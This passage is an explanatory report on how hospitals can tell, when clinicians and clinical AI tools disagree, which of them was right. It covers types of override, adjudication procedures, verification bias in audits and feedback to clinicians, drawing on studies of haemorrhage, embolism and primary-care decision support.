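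A small sample of reports would be manageable if it were random, but clinicians report some errors much more readily than others. False alarms interrupt them and are easy to recognise. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, fewer than one in five radiologists thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. When the AI misses a bleed, nothing interrupts the radiologist, and a radiologist who has also missed the bleed cannot report the error.

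Suppose a program gives 100 false alarms and misses 100 bleeds, and radiologists report 10% of the false alarms and 2% of the misses. The hospital receives ten reports of false alarms and two of misses. If it raises the alert threshold in response, the program will miss more bleeds.

The ratings can also mislead. One Brussels user gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an eye operation, confusing which muscle the surgeon had shortened. A dashboard that counted thumbs would have recorded this as a success. The model told another user that a patient was being considered for palliative care, and the user flagged this as a hallucination. Nothing in the notes supported this, but the physician remarked that it was true. Whether to count it as an error depends on whether the hospital checks answers against the notes or against the patient's actual situation.

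Griot and colleagues conclude that user ratings alone cannot support monitoring, and they suggest reviewing a random sample of conversations. They also propose logging indirect signals, such as how soon the user asks the next question. Some companies choose cases for review by the model's own uncertainty. *Always Learning* (Abercrombie, 2026) describes this practice at Apella, which sells software that tracks activity in operating rooms. This method doesn't depend on busy clinicians, but, like routing, it misses errors the model makes confidently. A hospital needs a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong overall.

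### Why an override does not prove a model error

Hospitals have decades of experience with clinicians overriding medication alerts, which warn that a prescription might conflict with an allergy or another drug. Most of these alerts use fixed rules, not machine learning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

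Physicians are right to ignore some alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found only 7.3% of 382 emergency-department alerts clinically relevant, although the drugs studied were chosen because physicians often overrode their alerts. Physicians were more often wrong in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which looked at drug-interaction alerts in primary care after the clinics had screened out many unimportant ones. Reviewers considered 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, and the rest exposed patients to dangers such as severe drops in blood pressure.

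An alert can also be correct when the physician is right to override it. Alsaidan and colleagues had two clinical pharmacists review 307 overridden alerts. The pharmacists judged that 246 alerts had followed their rules correctly and that physicians had been right to override 244. Both judgments must therefore apply to at least 183 of the 307. For example, an allergy warning may be correct, but the physician may still be right to prescribe the drug because the patient has since taken it without a reaction.

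Diagnostic disagreements offer a more direct test, because a later diagnosis can show who was right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports a Singapore study of disagreements between an AI program and readers of different seniority. The program was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. Retraining it to agree with the reader every time would therefore have made it less accurate.

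### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues argue that hospitals should learn from overrides instead of only trying to reduce them. *Closing the loop* (Spanakis, De Pauw and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for drug-interaction software but offers no data. An override is useful only if the hospital knows why it happened, and Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override. Their examples mostly concern SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure.

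| Type | Example | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says he has stopped taking his tablets, which the chart does not show | Add the missing information to what the model receives |
| Judgment | An experienced internist with the same data rejects the drug because of a high potassium level | Check who was right, then use the case to correct the model |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient and will do it next week | Leave the case out of training; fix the schedule or the timing of the alert |
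| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the treatment | Tell the model about the rule, and review the rule if it delays good care |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient to avoid the risk | Keep the recommendation and help the clinician carry it out |

Most overrides of an alert can be workflow overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These reasons don't contradict the advice. The hospital can check later whether the measurement was repeated, but it should not train the model on these overrides as if the advice had been wrong.

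Other workflow problems come from the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a patient's home medicines that appeared if the physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. The remedy is to change when the prompt appears.

For capability overrides, Singh and colleagues suggest adding practical help to the recommendation. The nurse practitioner would see confirmation that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within range, a starting dose, and a date for the next blood test.

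### The preference model

Singh and colleagues also propose a way to learn from overrides mathematically. They adapt the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for estimating how good two options are from people's choices between them. Developers of language models use the same formula to learn from human ratings. In simplified notation, the probability that a clinician prefers her own action to the recommendation is

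P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × d))

Here d is the value of her action minus the value of the recommendation, and w is a weight that rises with her capability in that area of medicine. Capability runs from 0 to 1. If w = 0.5 + 2.5 × capability, the weight is 0.5 for the least capable clinician and 3 for the most capable.

If the recommendation is better by 1 unit (d = −1), the least capable clinician overrides it with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, and the most capable with probability 1 / (1 + e^3), or about 5%. If the clinician's own action is better by 1 unit, the probabilities are 62% and 95%.

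The most capable clinician is about 20 times as likely to override the software when she is right as when she is wrong. For the least capable clinician, the ratio is only about 1.6, so her override is weak evidence of which action was better. The software therefore gives more weight to capable clinicians when it updates its estimates of each action's value.

The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a model stops making a correct recommendation because most clinicians cannot yet follow it. In their example, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians are unsure how to start an SGLT2 inhibitor and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. Software that weights all clinicians equally counts 35 votes for referral and 15 for the drug, and learns that referral is better.

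With the weights above, and capabilities of 0.2 for the 35 less experienced clinicians and 1 for the 15 experienced ones, each referral counts once and each acceptance three times. The drug then scores 45 and referral 35. The drug scores higher only if an experienced clinician's response counts more than about 2.3 times as much as a less experienced one's, and the paper gives no measured values for the weights.

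Suppressing a recommendation by mistake is hard to reverse. Once the software stops showing the recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so there are no new responses that could reveal the mistake. The override rate may even fall, which would look like an improvement.

### How far the proposal can be trusted

The formula does not fit the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the example, 70% of clinicians override a correct recommendation, but when the recommendation is better, the formula always gives a probability of override below 50%, however low the clinician's capability. With a capability of 0.2 and the values used above, the probability would be about 27%. In the formula, clinicians with low capability choose more randomly, whereas a nurse practitioner who has never prescribed a drug will consistently avoid it. A better formula would include a separate term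 for how difficult or risky the action is for that clinician.

The software also has to infer the type of override and the clinician's capability. It can draw on her past overrides, what she did instead, what her colleagues did and the reasons she gave, but the Saudi data show that stated reasons may contain little information. The estimates also depend on one another, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the combined calculation settles on a stable answer.

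The estimate of a clinician's capability can also fall when the clinician is right, because it depends on how well the software's current beliefs about the best action predict the clinician's responses. Suppose a nurse practitioner correctly notices that a recommended dose is too high for frail patients. Her overrides don't match the software's predictions, so her capability score falls and her next objection counts for less. A colleague who accepts every recommendation may score well because his responses are easy to predict.

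Singh and colleagues would check the trained model against patient outcomes and reject it if the actions it favors are associated with worse outcomes. They admit that this works only with careful causal analysis, since patients may have been sicker to begin with in the cases where clinicians override recommendations. A check across all patients could also miss an objection that concerns only a few of them.

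The score could do harm outside the software too. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps in which areas. A manager could use a low score to dismiss justified dissent, and clinicians who know about the score may stop objecting. Hospitals should use such scores only to offer help, and someone who cannot see the score should decide whether an override was right.

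Seniority is the obvious substitute for an inferred score, and Singh and colleagues suggest using it as a minimum. The Singapore figures support giving senior clinicians slightly more weight. Consultants were right in about 45% of their disagreements with the program and junior residents in 33%, a much smaller gap than the sixfold difference in weight between the two clinicians in the worked example. Heavy weighting also amplifies any bad habits that senior clinicians share.

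In this model, the value of an action depends on the payment contract as well as the patient. Singh and colleagues argue that paying for each visit encourages referrals, and that models should learn from clinics paid for results, such as controlled blood pressure. Payment may well explain why a clinician made a referral, so it belongs in the record. But a patient's medical needs do not change with the insurer, and a model that includes payment in its definition of the best action could learn to recommend what is profitable.

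The paper's predictions were untested when it appeared in April 2026. The authors work for Altitude and developed the framework from a single live deployment, so they have an interest in its success. A hospital can use the five types without the mathematics by assigning them by hand to a sample of overrides. It can also adopt two of the paper's less demanding safeguards against suppression. It can watch whether a model's recommendations drift towards simpler actions, and it can occasionally bring back recommendations that the model has stopped making, so that someone can check whether they were right.

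## Deciding who was right when clinician and model disagree

An override shows that the clinician and the model disagreed, but not which was right. In the head scan example, a senior radiologist settled the question by re-reading the scan and looking at a second one from the next day. A hospital with hundreds of disagreements needs a fixed procedure, because its findings depend on which cases it checks, what the reviewers see and what counts as proof.

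### Adjudication step by step

A hospital that cannot review every disagreement should start by drawing a random sample. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) describes a model that extracts data from stroke patients' records. Where the model and non-expert staff disagreed, the researchers drew 20 cases at random for each of eight clinical variables and sent them to experts.

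Cases chosen because they are easy to check are less useful. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an AI program reading chest X-rays flagged rib fractures that the radiology reports did not mention. The researchers checked 11 of these cases, chosen partly because the patient had also had a chest CT during the same visit. Cases chosen this way can show that radiologists sometimes miss fractures, but not how often.

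The hospital then has to decide what reviewers may see. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), the senior haematologist who settled disagreements used the same record, with the same cut-off date, as the people who had disagreed. A cut-off lets reviewers judge whether the right answer was available at the time, but they also need later scans and test results to find out what was true. A hospital can ask for both judgments, showing reviewers the later information only after they have recorded an answer without it.

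Reviewers should also be blinded, so that they do not know which answer came from the model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians rate cases independently, without seeing the machine's score or each other's ratings, and that a rule for resolving disagreements be set in advance. For the head scan, the reviewer would receive the images and the question "Is there a haemorrhage?", without the report or the program's output. If reviewers must compare two written answers, the software can label them A and B in random order.

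*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) shows what can happen without blinding. A clinician and a machine separately graded how important facts were to a clinical note, and disagreed on 15 of them. The clinician reviewed those 15 again the same day, with the machine's grade and reasoning on the screen, and raised five to "critical". One of the five was a cough in a patient whose calf findings made a clot in the lungs more likely. The clinician may have noticed something in the machine's reasoning that they had overlooked in a quick first pass, or may simply have been persuaded by it. A hospital that uses such second looks should keep the clinician's first, blind verdict on file.

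*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* is also harder to interpret because the adjudicating radiologist was not blinded. The radiologist could see both the original report and the AI output, and almost always sided with the report. The program may have been wrong in almost all of these disagreements, but the design cannot show how much the finished report influenced the verdicts.

When reviewers disagree, the hospital can have them discuss the case, pass it to someone more senior, or take a vote. Järlevi and colleagues had a general radiologist review the Stockholm scans and sent those that remained uncertain to a neuroradiologist. The stroke researchers took a vote, weighted by expertise, among two senior physicians and four medical students.

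If reviewers' errors are independent, the best weight for the vote of a reviewer who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If a senior physician is right 95% of the time and each student 70%, the physician's vote weighs 2.94 and each student's 0.85, so three students could not outvote her but four could. In discussion, one reviewer can point out something the others missed, but junior reviewers may give way to senior ones. Recording everyone's verdict before the discussion shows how often that happens.

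Some cases have no clear answer, and reviewers need a way to say so. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a study in which reviewers judged whether patients matched clinical trials. Those who disagreed with a reference panel then read the panel's reasoning and could revise their verdict, stand by it, or call the case ambiguous. The researchers told them that standing by their verdict was acceptable.

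Researchers often drop cases that reviewers cannot decide. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded scans on which three senior radiologists could not confidently agree. This can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the cases that divide experts are usually hard. If a model is right in 900 of 950 decided cases and reviewers cannot decide another 50, its accuracy is 94.7% on the decided cases but could be anywhere from 90% to 95% on all 1,000. The hospital should report that range.

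Reviewers should record how certain they are even when they reach a verdict. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses classifying plasma cells in bone marrow, where a diagnosis of the cancer myeloma requires at least 10% of a certain kind of plasma cell. Experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells, and a majority vote erases the fact that a cell was borderline. Reviewers can keep that information by using a soft label. If three of five reviewers call a cell a plasma cell, the label is 0.6 instead of "yes".

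It also helps to record the kind of disagreement. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* separates answers that mean the same thing, or differ only in detail, from errors that would not alter a decision and from conclusions that would change treatment. A hospital can use these categories to keep differences in wording out of its collection of model errors.

### Choosing a reference standard

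No reference standard is free of error, and the most convincing ones are often available for only a few patients.

| Reference standard | Cost | Delay | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | An invasive procedure and a pathologist's time | Usually days | The needle misses the diseased tissue; pathologists disagree on borderline samples |
| Follow-up imaging | Another scan, often with more radiation | Hours to months | Disease appears, heals or responds to treatment between scans |
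| Later diagnosis | Low per case once records are linked | Weeks to years | Patients go elsewhere; the later disease may be new |
| Expert panel | Several specialists' time | Days to weeks | Experts share blind spots or influence each other |
| Statistical pooling | Several readings per case, plus analysis | Days to weeks | The method may wrongly assume that raters err independently |

A hospital cannot order a biopsy just to resolve a disagreement between a clinician and a model, so biopsy results exist mainly for patients in whom someone already suspected disease. Imaging results and later diagnoses are similarly incomplete, because patients who feel well tend not to return. An expert panel can review anyone's records, so it is the usual choice for a random sample.

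*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with the ward diagnoses at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases, first separately and then together, for about $40 per case. At that price, adjudicating the 832 disagreements in the worked example below would cost about $33,000.

A second set of specialists re-scored 30 of the models' answers. Their agreement with the original panels, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.41 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.15 for the list of alternative diagnoses, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second group did not see the patients' records, which may explain part of the disagreement.

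Bassett and colleagues also sent their most senior specialists 20 cases on which the models and the first panels disagreed most. They report that these specialists favoured the models' combined diagnoses over the panels'. The specialists could see both diagnoses, and 20 extreme cases are weak evidence about the other 280. But the result is a reason not to treat a panel's verdict as final when several models disagree with it.

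Statistical pooling estimates the truth from how often several raters agree with each other, without assuming that any one of them is correct. A rater who often disagrees with everyone else gets a lower estimated accuracy and less weight. This works if raters make different mistakes. If they all tend to miss thin bleeds along the tentorium, their agreement will count as strong evidence that there is no bleed.

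Pooling also takes a lot of expert time. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees produced 103,592 readings of 50,312 chest X-rays. The median reading took 5.3 minutes, though the readers also had to explain their reasoning aloud and trace where they were looking.

### Radiologists and AI in pulmonary embolism

The largest of these studies of disagreement in routine care concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the introduction of an FDA-cleared program at eight sites of an American academic health system between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. Doctors ordered all the scans because they suspected a clot.

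When the program detected a clot, it moved the scan up the reading list and displayed an orange alert with a heat map. When it detected nothing, the radiologist saw a grey indicator. The researchers used software to search the written reports for each radiologist's diagnosis.

AI results were available for 53,880 scans. The radiologist and the program both found no clot in 87.8% of them and both found one in 8.9%. Only the program found a clot in 1.7%, and only the radiologist did in 1.6%, for a total of roughly 1,800 disagreements. On average, radiologists accepted 84% of the program's positive results and 97% of its negative ones.

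Radiologists rejected about 30% of the program's positive results when it was first introduced and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They overruled its negative results in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Radiologists varied widely around these averages. At the 95th percentile of rejection rates, radiologists rejected about 65% of positive results at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. Men rejected 18.0% of positive results and women 11.6%, while experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who moved the cursor over the program's key image in about a quarter of alerts agreed with the program most often, in 90.9% of cases. Those who did so least and those who did so most both agreed in about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists reject alerts without looking at them and others reject them because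 they look closely.

The fall in disagreement could mean that radiologists learned from later results when to trust the program. It could also reflect automation bias, or pressure from the institution to avoid being blamed for a missed clot. The rejection rate cannot separate these explanations. Suppose the program flags 100 scans, 85 with a real clot and 15 without:

| | Flags rejected | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected |
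|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Second year, if they deferred | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In this invented example, three patients without a clot receive a wrong diagnosis after learning and nine after deference, although the rejection rate is the same in both cases. A hospital would have to adjudicate a sample of rejected and accepted flags each year to tell learning from deference.

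Patient outcomes do not settle the question either. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% before the program to 5.1% afterwards. Emergency scans also rose from 56% to 75% of the total, so the two groups of patients are too different to show whether the program affected mortality.

The researchers used follow-up scans to see how disagreements turned out. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had a follow-up scan within 30 days.

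| Second scan | First scan: only the radiologist found a clot | First scan: only the AI found a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither found a clot | 54.2% | 65.4% |
| Both found a clot | 14.6% | 30.8% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 31.2% | 3.8% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 0% | 0% |

The radiologists may have been wrong in fewer than 54.2% of the cases where they alone saw a clot, because a patient with that diagnosis would normally receive blood thinners and the clot may have gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the program had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36.1% of follow-up scans.

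When only the AI had found a clot, the patient would usually have gone untreated. The 30.8% in whom both the AI and the radiologist later saw a clot may therefore include patients whose clot the radiologist had missed at first, but also patients who developed a new one in between.

These percentages are based on very few patients. They and the paper's test statistics correspond to 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot and 26 in whom only the AI had. These patients were also not typical, since doctors ordered a second scan for 9.4% of patients after a radiologist-only diagnosis, compared with 3.5% after both had found nothing. The radiologists could also see the AI's output on the second scan. The follow-up scans show that the radiologists and the AI were each probably right some of the time, but they don't show how often.

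### How many disagreements reveal a clinician's error

Studies that re-read the images give a more direct answer, but their yields vary widely. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* compared a program's results and the final radiology reports with expert readings of head scans taken after an injury. The program missed 11 bleeds and raised 46 false alarms. The reports missed one bleed and described two that were not there, and the program was right about all three. A hospital would therefore have had to examine 60 disagreements to find three errors in its reports.

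| Study | Cases re-examined | Errors by the reporting radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* | 546 scans on which program and report differed | 2 |
| *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* | 60 scans on which program and report differed | 3, including 1 missed bleed |
| *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* | 17 scans with a clot flagged by the program but not found in the report by text search | 10 missed clots |
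| Järlevi and colleagues | 385 scans flagged by any radiologist or program | 24 bleeds missed by the first radiologist, 8 of them also by the second |

The yield was highest where radiologists were least likely to be looking for the disease. Doctors had ordered the heart scans for other reasons, so a clot in the lungs was easy to overlook. The head scans, by contrast, came from patients with a recent injury, in whom bleeding was the main concern. The yield also depends on how a study defines disagreement. The lung nodule study counted differences in size and location, and 206 of its 546 disagreements did not involve a nodule that would have affected the patient's care.

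A hospital can start by reviewing a random sample of perhaps 100 disagreements to estimate how often its own clinicians are wrong in such cases. If they almost never are, it can send clinicians only the disagreements with serious consequences and use the rest to study the model's false alarms.

### Why checking only the disagreements misleads

Verification bias is the distortion that results when a hospital checks a non-random selection of cases against the truth. A hospital that reviews only disagreements introduces this bias because it misses every error that the model and the clinician share.

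Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show disease. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the clinicians 85% and 98%, and their errors are independent. The expected results are:

| | Disease (1,000) | No disease (9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Both report disease | 765 | 9 |
| Only the model reports disease | 135 | 441 |
| Only the clinician reports disease | 85 | 171 |
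| Neither reports disease | 15 | 8,379 |

The hospital adjudicates all 832 disagreements correctly. It accepts the other 9,168 cases without checking them, including the 24 in which the clinician and the model were both wrong.

The hospital now counts 765 + 9 + 135 + 85 = 994 patients with disease. The model flagged 909 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 909 / 994 = 91.4% instead of 90%. The hospital leaves out the 15 shared misses and counts nine false alarms as successes.

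That error is small, but it grows when the clinicians get worse. Suppose they catch only 50 of the 100 patients the model misses, instead of 85, perhaps because they have come to rely on it. The hospital then counts 959 patients with disease, and the model's sensitivity appears to be 909 / 959 = 94.8%. The model has not changed, but its measured sensitivity rises because the clinicians catch fewer of its misses.

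The clinicians' own decline is almost invisible. Their true sensitivity falls from 85% to 81.5%, but their apparent sensitivity falls only from 86.4% to 85.9%. Disagreements also drop from 832 to 797, which a manager might take as a sign of progress.

Specificity hardly changes, appearing as 95.1% instead of 95% for the model in the original example, because a few missed patients make little difference among some 9,000 healthy ones. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes the same pattern in screening trials, where unobserved cases can seriously inflate sensitivity but usually have a negligible effect on specificity. According to *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, the size of the bias depends on how common the disease is, how many patients have a further procedure, and how likely both tests are to miss the same case.

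It is optimistic to assume that the clinician's and the model's errors are independent, because a faint bleed is hard for both to detect. In Stockholm, the first radiologist missed 24 of 176 bleeds and Aidoc's program missed 17. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 2.3 shared misses, but there were at least 7. The ratio was similar in Geneva, with at least 6 shared misses against an expected 1.9.

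Statisticians call the practice of settling only the disagreements with a further test discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, reports that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers investigated samples on which a new laboratory test and the comparison method disagreed and reported what they found, but did not use it to recalculate the test's accuracy. A hospital can likewise use adjudicated disagreements for teaching without publishing a sensitivity based on them.

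### Auditing cases on which everyone agreed

Hospitals can correct this by also adjudicating a random sample of the cases where the clinician and model agree, and weighting each result by the number of cases it represents. In the version of the example with weaker clinicians, the model and the clinicians agree that 8,429 scans show no disease, but both missed disease in 50 of them. If the hospital audits 500 of the 8,429 scans at random, each audited scan represents about 17 scans (8,429 / 500).

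The audit will find about three of the 50 shared misses. Multiplying three by the weight gives an estimate of 51 shared misses. Adding these to the 959 known patients lowers the model's estimated sensitivity from 94.8% to 90.0%. A complete audit would also sample the 774 cases in which both reported disease, nine of which are false alarms, and weight those results separately.

Three misses are too few for a precise estimate. If the audit finds three in 500 scans, the whole group could contain anywhere from about 10 to 147 shared misses, which would put sensitivity between about 82% and 94%. The audit also has a 5% chance of finding none, which would wrongly reassure the hospital. If the hospital repeats the audit for four such batches of scans, it should find about 12 misses in total, which narrows the range to 26 to 88 shared misses per batch.

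Each audit of 500 scans would take one radiologist about 44 hours at the chest X-ray readers' pace of 5.3 minutes a scan. At $40 per case, which is what the Johannesburg panels cost, an audit would cost $20,000, or nearly $7,000 for each shared miss found. With the better clinicians, an audit would find fewer than one shared miss on average.

An audit of cases on which the clinician and the model agreed mainly provides a trustworthy estimate of how often both are wrong. Funders may object to the expense if it finds few errors, but a low count is good news if the auditors are skilled. Agreed cases should be mixed with disagreements in one list, because auditors who know that everyone agreed on a case are more likely to agree too. Even a careful audit gives only a minimum estimate of that rate, because the auditors will also miss some errors, such as a bleed too faint for them to see.

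The Stockholm researchers did not recheck the scans that the radiologists and the model both called negative. They acknowledge that some of these scans may show bleeds, but consider the risk of missing a clinically significant one minimal because two radiologists had read each scan. But both radiologists missed eight of the bleeds that the study confirmed. Re-reading a random sample of a few hundred of the agreed negatives would have tested the assumption.

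### Finding more shared errors with the same effort

A hospital can find more shared misses by sampling most heavily where it expects them. It could choose scans with a model score just below the alert threshold, or scans that a separate program rates as difficult. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict from a chest X-ray whether radiologists would disagree with each other or with an AI. Their model could help select these scans.

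Suppose the 1,000 agreed negatives with the highest scores contain 30 of the 50 shared misses. If the hospital audits 300 of these and 200 of the other 7,429, it will find nine or ten misses instead of three. When the hospital estimates the total number of misses, each audited case from the high-scoring group counts as about 3.3 cases and each from the rest as about 37. Without these weights, the hospital would greatly overestimate how often the model fails.

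This audit finds three times as many misses as the simple random one but estimates their total number no more precisely. It is less likely to catch the 20 misses among the low-scoring scans, and each one it catches adds 37 to the estimate. To improve the estimate as well, the hospital would have to review more low-scoring scans, splitting the audit into about 150 high-scoring scans and 350 others. The best split therefore depends on whether the hospital mainly wants teaching cases or an accurate error rate.

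Another option is to run a second model on the cases where the clinician and the first model agree, and review those it flags. Of the seven bleeds in Stockholm that both the first radiologist and Aidoc's program missed, the second radiologist found five, and the other two programs between them found the remaining two. But those programs also raised 105 and 94 false alarms.

A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Bassett and colleagues found that language models tended to do well and badly on the same cases, and that models from the same company were often especially alike. A hospital should therefore look for a second model from another developer, ideally one trained on different data, and should still audit some cases that neither model flagged.

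Later outcomes can reveal misses that every reader and model shared. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*, Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a learning health system compare both the model's and the clinician's predictions with the record of the patient's next visits. For lung clots, the software could list every patient whose scan the radiologist and the model both read as negative but who was diagnosed with a clot within 30 days, and a radiologist could re-read the first scan.

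This takes little expert time, but it covers only patients whose disease is later found, and the model may have changed the outcome by prompting treatment. The re-reader also needs some scans from patients who stayed well, mixed in without labels, because someone who knows that a clot was found later is more likely to see one on the first scan.

Linking the records is often the hardest part. If a patient with a missed clot goes to another hospital a week later, the first hospital will keep counting the scan as a correct negative unless the two can connect their records. Kukhareva and colleagues examined 23 national networks of American health records and listed privacy and linkage among the common barriers. Most of the networks give outside researchers data without direct identifiers. Researchers may be able to tell from such data that misses occur, but the hospital may not be able to trace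 a miss to a particular scan.

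## Showing clinicians their own errors

Once adjudication confirms that a clinician was wrong, someone has to tell her, because in ordinary practice clinicians often never learn of their errors. Suppose the resident in the head scan example had missed the bleed. Her shift ends in the morning, and another team takes over the patient. If he becomes confused two weeks later, his family may take him to a different hospital, where the radiologist who sees the blood has no reason to look up who read the first scan. If he recovers without treatment, nobody learns of the bleed.

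Sánchez cites estimates that outpatient diagnostic errors affect about 12 million American adults a year, and that diagnostic errors of all kinds kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year.

The feedback that does reach clinicians can mislead them. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, phones patients eight days after a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, used these calls to find out which patients had sought care elsewhere. Among patients given inappropriate medicines, 7.9% had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. A clinician who judged her prescribing by whether patients stayed with the clinic would wrongly conclude that the inappropriate prescriptions were better.

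### Electronic triggers and peer learning

Before they had AI, hospitals already looked for missed diagnoses with electronic triggers. A trigger is a fixed rule for searching records for a pattern that often follows a missed diagnosis, such as an unplanned hospital admission within two weeks of a clinic visit, or a suspicious chest X-ray with no follow-up scan. A reviewer then reads the selected charts and decides whether the clinician could have made the diagnosis earlier. Many of these patients will have received good care, because diseases progress and people develop new ones.

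Triggers find errors nobody has reported. At Penda, staff filed 12 patient safety reports during a study of almost 40,000 visits, while physicians who read a sample of the notes found diagnostic errors in about three visits in ten. Most of those errors probably did no serious harm, but the clinicians could still have learned from them. A trigger finds only patterns that someone has specified in advance, and only in records the hospital holds.

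Radiologists have long reviewed each other's work. In scored peer review, a radiologist who opens a patient's earlier scan for comparison also grades a colleague's report on it, on a scale from full agreement to a miss that should rarely happen. But radiologists are reluctant to give colleagues bad grades, two reviewers may grade the same miss differently, and a grade does not show why the original radiologist missed the finding.

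Many departments have therefore moved to peer learning, in which radiologists still review each other's cases but no longer grade them. Radiologists submit misses and good catches, a coordinator tells the original reader privately, and the department discusses selected cases without names. The department no longer has individual error rates, but these were often of little use because a single reader may miss only one or two cases a year, as in Stockholm.

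A model can add to these methods by warning the clinician before her decision is final, or by searching finished cases for errors.

### A warning before the decision is final

Penda's clinics rely on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In January 2025 Penda gave half of them AI Consult, a tool inside the electronic record. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the history or the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can still keep her original decision.

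Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first the tool checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The first version also showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which AI Consult double-checked a clinical officer's care of an infant. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope and referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

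Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult in 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

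Clinicians' behaviour before the first alert also changed. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI group had at least one section whose first draft drew a red alert. By the end, the rate had fallen to 35%. For the other clinicians, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some errors. They may also have learned what to include in the notes to avoid alerts, since missing vital signs alone could cause a red alert.

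The ratings have a similar weakness, because the physicians saw only the notes, which were longer in the AI group, and may have mistaken better documentation for better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed little more than chance would predict on whether it contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23). A check that does not depend on the notes would be more convincing. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate similar support at two Nigerian clinics.

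Penda and OpenAI ran the Nairobi study together. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis.

### Whether patients did better

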